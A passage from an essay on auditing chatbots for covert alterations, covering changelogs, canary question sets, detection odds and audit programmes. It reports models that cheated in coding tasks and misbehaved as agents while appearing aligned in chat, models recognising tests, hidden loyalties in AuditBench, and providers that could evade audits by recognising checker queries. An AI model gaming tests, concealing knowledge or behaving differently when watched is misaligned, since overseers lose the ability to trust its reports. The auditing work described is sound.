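A changelog can't replace independent tests. Some operators will leave changes out of it, a government that orders a change can forbid the company to mention it, and an intruder won't record what they changed. Companies could at least publish the number of government orders they receive, where the law allows, as many already do for requests for user data.

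The most serious objection is that a detailed entry about dangerous knowledge could show attackers where to look. Two cases from late 2026 suggest that a company can announce a restriction without revealing much.

In October, Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, gives more detail. Moonshot removed the material from both the training texts and its reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Moonshot said it did this because it didn't want to publish weights that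 raised the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

This disclosure covers the subject, the method, the reason and a measured effect without revealing the missing material. Outsiders can test the published model, but they can't check the 90.5% figure without the unrestricted version. Moonshot's figures also don't show whether the model's knowledge of harmless related topics, such as the history of famous computer viruses, got worse.

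Hosting companies may also fail to pass a disclosure on to users. Together AI's November 5 changelog entry for Kimi K3.1 Pro gives the model's price, context length and numerical precision, but doesn't mention the removed data. A developer who relied on that entry might mistake a deliberate gap in the model's knowledge for a hosting fault.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

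OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. They have also restricted access to the research, Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. They are bringing forward safeguards on both public and internal models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026).

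Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the common cipher AES. The attacks did not affect any system in use. It seems reasonable to publish the details of a problem when nobody is exposed, and only its existence when many people are.

The December announcement, though, is incomplete as a notice to users. A student whose chatbot refuses to explain an old cipher next month will not know whether the new safeguard or an unrelated fault caused the refusal. The companies could publish, with little benefit to attackers, the names of the affected models, the starting date and the kinds of question that should still get an answer.

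SB 53 already contains a model for cases where a developer has reason to withhold information. A developer may redact its published documents to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets, but it must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### A useful changelog entry

Here are two invented entries, one for a correction and one for a restriction.

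| Field | Correction | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Death toll of the 1974 Velmar Dam disaster, from 212 to 219 | The chatbot now refuses requests for working attacks on certain encryption systems |
| Where in the system | Weights of version 4.2, in the app and the API | Input filter, in the app only |
| Why | The reopened inquiry revised its count | Attackers could use the answers before people upgrade their systems |
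| At whose request | The company's own staff | The company, after consulting a government agency |
| From what date | October 12, 2026, 09:00 UTC; all users by October 13 | November 3, 2026, 15:00 UTC; all users at once |
| How it was tested | 20 answers to each of six wordings, before and after; no unexpected changes in 400 control facts | Refusals of 1,000 harmless cryptography questions rose from 8 to 14 |
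| What is withheld | Nothing | Names of the systems and the test prompts; an outside auditor has both |

The "where" field helps outsiders choose what to check. After the correction, the weights should have a new signed hash. After the restriction, the API should still answer as before, and if it also starts refusing, something else has changed.

Companies will probably resist naming who asked for a change, but this may be the information users need most. Readers would have very different reasons to look into a new death toll if the request came from the owners of the dam rather than the company's own staff. If a court order or privacy prevents naming the requester, the entry can give a category, such as "a government" or "a private individual".

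Along with the date of a change, the company should give the time and the length of the rollout. GPT-4o's update took two days to reach everyone, and a checker who collected answers during those days would have mixed two versions in one sample. The company should also include control questions in its test results. In the restriction above, the six extra refusals show a small burden on harmless users, which the company can then try to reduce.

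A reversal or an emergency fix should get its own entry, and old entries should stay online unchanged. If a fix is too urgent to write the entry first, the company could publish the entry within a few days. A host such as Together AI should copy the developer's entry or link to it.

A company can't disclose every answer that shifts in training, so it needs a threshold. A sensible threshold would cover any deliberate change to a factual answer, any new subject the system refuses to discuss, and any unexpected change that the company's canary set detects.

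## What a targeted alteration can escape, and how to combine the checks

Without a changelog entry, a checker can find an altered fact only by asking about it in a phrasing that the alteration affects. A model edited to say that Ada Morell was born in Lyon instead of Turin may answer thousands of other questions as before. It may even still answer "Turin" when asked where "the designer of the Velmar Dam", who is Morell, was born.

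### The odds of asking the right question

Suppose a model can answer M factual questions and someone has altered m of the answers. A question picked at random misses the altered facts with probability 1 − m/M, and n independent questions all miss them with probability (1 − m/M)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$P=1-\left(1-\frac{m}{M}\right)^n$$

Nobody knows how many facts a large model has learned, but a million is a convenient figure.

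| Altered facts out of a million | Caught with 1,000 questions | Caught with 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |

Random questions are therefore a reasonable way to detect a large campaign of edits, but impractical for detecting a single edit. A 95% chance of catching one altered fact would take 950,000 different questions. Edits often damage neighbouring facts too, but the chance of detection can still be low. If the change to Morell's birthplace also garbled nine other facts about her, 1,000 random questions would have only a 1% chance of catching at least one of the ten.

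The formula assumes that any question about an altered fact reveals the change. If only half the possible wordings reveal it, the chance that 3,000 questions detect a campaign of 1,000 alterations falls from 95% to 78%.

Even broad changes are hard to find without a hint. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity did less well. Some of the behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, which makes them much easier to find than a single altered fact.

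### Guessing the motive

A checker can improve the odds by listing facts that somebody has a reason to alter. If the list has L facts and the altered one is on it with probability q, then n different questions drawn from the list catch it with probability

$$P=q\,\frac{n}{L}$$

If the list has 10,000 contested facts, q is 0.8 and the checker asks 1,000 questions, P is 8%, or 80 times the chance with random questions. If the list had only 1,000 facts, the checker could ask about all of them, and P would rise to 30% even if q were as low as 0.3.

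But q is a guess about other people's motives. Morell's birthplace looks like a harmless control fact unless the checker knows that Lyon wants to open a museum about her. Someone planning an alteration can also guess which facts a newsroom would watch, and might change the year of the dam's last inspection instead of the death toll. This is a reason to keep some random questions.

The newsroom can also change its selection every month. If it draws a fresh 1,000 questions from the same 10,000 each time, a lasting alteration to a listed fact has a 10% chance of coming up in any one month, and over a year

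$$1-0.9^{12}\approx 0.72$$

The newsroom needs a reference sample for all 10,000 facts from the start. At the prices used for the canary set, nine answers per fact would cost about $20. A program could write most of the questions, and people would need to look up sources only for the answers that change.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes simulating a new model's deployment because fixed test suites may be too narrow to cover all the uses in which the model could misbehave. Simulation should work well for common failures, but a realistic sample of requests would contain almost nothing about Morell.

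### Changes that only some people see

An alteration may affect only one language, group of users, date or kind of request. A newsroom that tests only in English from one paid account could ask about the altered fact and still get the original answer.

A reseller's cheaper service can fail a check that its more expensive one passes. Fang and colleagues tested seven reseller platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper service failed to match the official model on five platforms, and the more expensive one failed on only one. An auditor who had bought only the more expensive service would have missed most of the mismatches.

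The kind of task matters too. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat in coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Although that study concerned conduct rather than facts, it's a reason to put some factual questions inside larger tasks, for example by asking for a school worksheet about the dam and checking the death toll in it.

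The reasoning setting is another condition to vary. In Kaplan's experiments, a few hundred tokens of reasoning kept most of the effects of harmful training out of the answers. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to have about half as much effect.

Covering every combination quickly becomes expensive. With 1,000 facts, six wordings, seven languages, three countries and reasoning on or off, there are 252,000 combinations. One answer to each would cost about $560, nearly all of it for the reasoning, and the reference sample would cost the same again. It is cheaper to ask about each fact nine times, choosing the wording, language, country and reasoning setting at random each time. If an alteration affects only Italian, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the nine questions will be in Italian. One odd answer is weak evidence of an alteration, but the newsroom can then repeat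 that question.

Brief alterations are harder to catch. If an alteration lasts two days around an election, a monthly test has about a 7% chance of falling within it, and a weekly test has about a 29% chance. Daily questions make more sense for the few facts most likely to be altered at such a time.

An altered model can behave normally until it meets a condition known only to whoever altered it, so output tests can never rule out a hidden change. Google DeepMind's diffing agents, which could compare both versions of a model, were better at finding a changed behaviour than at finding what triggered it.

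### When the provider recognises the questions

A provider that can tell which questions come from a checker can answer those with the original model and all others with the altered one. If it recognises 90% of the 3,000 questions in the earlier example, only 300 still test the altered model, and the chance of catching a campaign of 1,000 alterations falls from 95% to 26%. If it recognises them all, the checker will publish a clean result for an altered model, which is worse than not testing at all.

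Cai and colleagues list some of the signs that could reveal a test, including questions from known benchmarks and the same prompt repeated many times. A provider could also make a substitution harder to detect by applying it to only some requests. In the researchers' experiments, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a quantized version of a 70-billion-parameter model and the rest came from the original.

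Questions that look like ordinary requests are harder to single out. Instead of "Where was Ada Morell born?", the newsroom could ask for help with a plaque that gives her home town. The reference sample has to use the same natural wording. Fang and colleagues tried several such changes of format, including having another model rewrite the questions in natural language, and still detected every substitution they tested, with no false alarms. New questions are also cheap to generate, and theirs cost $7.07 for 3,696 questions for six leading models.

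Spreading the questions over several days, accounts and networks also helps disguise them. Some services may not allow one customer to hold several accounts, so an auditor could recruit volunteers who already use the chatbot. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test suits this approach because it requires sending each question only once. The border inputs used for change detection are much harder to disguise because they are odd single tokens that the checker has to send repeatedly.

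The provider sees every question the newsroom asks, so even a private set of questions gradually becomes less useful. If the weights are public, the newsroom can run the model itself to record the reference answers, which lets it keep some questions that it has never sent to the provider.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish real conversations from test transcripts in a mixed set of 746. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. These scores measure how well models recognise tests when asked, not how often they notice a test unprompted or act on it.

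Evidence is mixed on whether recognition changes their behaviour. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same anyway. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others.

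When a single fact has been altered, the provider is probably a bigger worry than the model when it comes to detecting a test. ROME replaces the model's stored answer about Morell, and nothing in the method makes the model return to "Turin" when it is tested. A model trained to withhold a fact might do so, because it can still produce the true answer.

### Five situations and the checks that suit them

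In this table, "detects" means the check shows a change, and "locates" means it also shows which answer or which part of the system changed.

| Check | One fact edited | A topic newly refused | System prompt changed | Cheaper model substituted | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint monitoring | May miss | Misses a filter | Detects, if that endpoint uses the prompt | Detects | Detects |
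| Canary set with controls | Locates, if the fact is in the set | Locates, if the topic is in the set | Detects, if it affects a question in the set | Detects | Detects, and locates changes to facts in the set |
| Comparing app and API | Misses | Locates a filter used only in the app | Locates, if only the app uses the prompt | Misses, if both use the substitute | Misses, if both use the new model |
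| Model identity test | Misses | Usually misses | May detect | Detects | Usually detects |
| Comparing weights | Locates | Detects training, misses a filter | Misses | Misses, if the provider hands over the right file but serves another | Detects, but can hide a single edit |
| Diffing of answers | Usually misses | May detect | Detects a broad effect | Detects | Detects |
| Attestation | Locates in the weights, if made after the audit | Misses a filter, unless the hardware measures it | Misses, unless the hardware measures the prompt | Locates in the weights | Locates in the weights |

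Only two of these checks can identify a single edited fact: a canary set that includes the right question and a comparison of the weights before and after the edit.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap logprob monitoring as a first step, with alarms leading to a fuller investigation. That is sensible for substitutions and retraining, but a single edit may never set off an alarm, so the canary set needs to run on its own schedule.

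### A programme for users

Someone who only uses a chatbot can choose five or ten factual questions whose answers matter to them and ask each one three times, in a new chat each time. They should save the replies with the date and repeat the test every month and after any announced update. If an answer changes, they should check the fact in a primary source rather than ask the chatbot which version is right. This takes perhaps half an hour a month and will catch a complete change in one of those answers, but little else.

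A developer whose software depends on a model can automate the work with a program that requests a pinned version, records 50 answers to each of 20 important questions and then asks each question three times a week. Testing 20 questions weekly makes 1,040 tests a year, so the corrected threshold is 0.05/1,040, or about 0.000048. A complete flip has a p-value of about 0.000043, just below the threshold. The checks take about 4,100 short requests in the first year and cost less than $1.

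Hourly endpoint monitoring would add $0.14 a year with logprobs, or about $2.20 with border inputs. The choice may depend on the provider, because in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 logprobs per token, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none. If the monitoring raises an alarm but the 20 answers stay the same, the developer can check the changelog and run a wider set of questions once. The developer should also ask some of the 20 questions through the finished product, because the product's prompts and search tools can change an answer too.

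### A programme for auditors

An auditor without access to the weights, such as the newsroom, should put most of its effort into choosing and documenting facts. Preparing 1,000 facts takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each. Asking each question nine times costs about $2 a month, or $38 with reasoning. The auditor can add the larger bank of 10,000 questions for about $20. Checking a reseller's model costs at most $0.67 for the models Fang and colleagues tested. The auditor should also test the app and the API on the same day.

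An auditor with access to the weights should first save a copy of every released version and record the dates when it was in use. A model with a trillion weights at 16-bit precision takes up 2 TB and fits on one disk. Subtracting one version from the next takes little computing power and may reveal an edit that no one thought to ask about. If the developer has retrained the model between versions, the auditor should ask for the intermediate copies. Training a crosscoder for models of about 8 billion weights takes around four chip-days, or just under $300 at $3 per chip-hour, but training one for a large commercial model would cost far more.

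Access to the weights also helps with new refusals. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to read from a model's internal activity which answer it recognises as correct, even when it gives another. If the reading still favours "212" for the death toll at the Velmar Dam, the model is withholding the number. If there is no signal, the model may have lost the number or never learned it, and the auditor needs the old version's answers to tell which. The method requires an earlier or honest copy of the same model, and a model could be trained to evade it. *Seamless Deception* (2026) argues that auditors should get the weights of new models because they cannot reliably audit concealed knowledge through an API alone.

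The auditor should report what the questions covered along with the result, as in "No change in 1,000 listed facts, asked in English and Italian through the API", so that readers can judge the claim. Reporting only "No alterations found" would suggest much more than the test can support.

### A programme for governments

A regulator can afford to monitor many services at once. Checking 200 endpoints hourly with border inputs would cost about $440 a year. Asking 20 chatbots 1,000 questions in seven languages nine times a month would take about 15 million requests and cost around $3,300 a year. Staff would cost far more. Five specialists to write the questions in every language and investigate the alarms would cost $1 million, at $200,000 each.

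Where the law allows, a government regulator could also require developers to keep the weights, system prompts and filter rules of every version, and could inspect them after a suspicious change. The regulator should test the model from ordinary accounts without warning, because a company can easily recognise requests from the regulator's own account.

An agency that buys a chatbot can use the contract to ask for a dated changelog, advance notice of new versions, and attestation that covers the system prompt and filters as well as the weights. In Cai and colleagues' test, serving a busy model inside protected hardware reduced output by about 3%. A vendor that spends $10 million a year on computing might therefore need about $300,000 more a year to serve the same number of users.

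None of these checks protects the public if the government itself wants the answer changed. For its own chatbots, a government could let a court, a parliamentary auditor or a university hold the private questions and publish the results without asking permission. The outside body would need its own copies of the old weights and prompts, and a budget that the agency running the chatbot can't cut.
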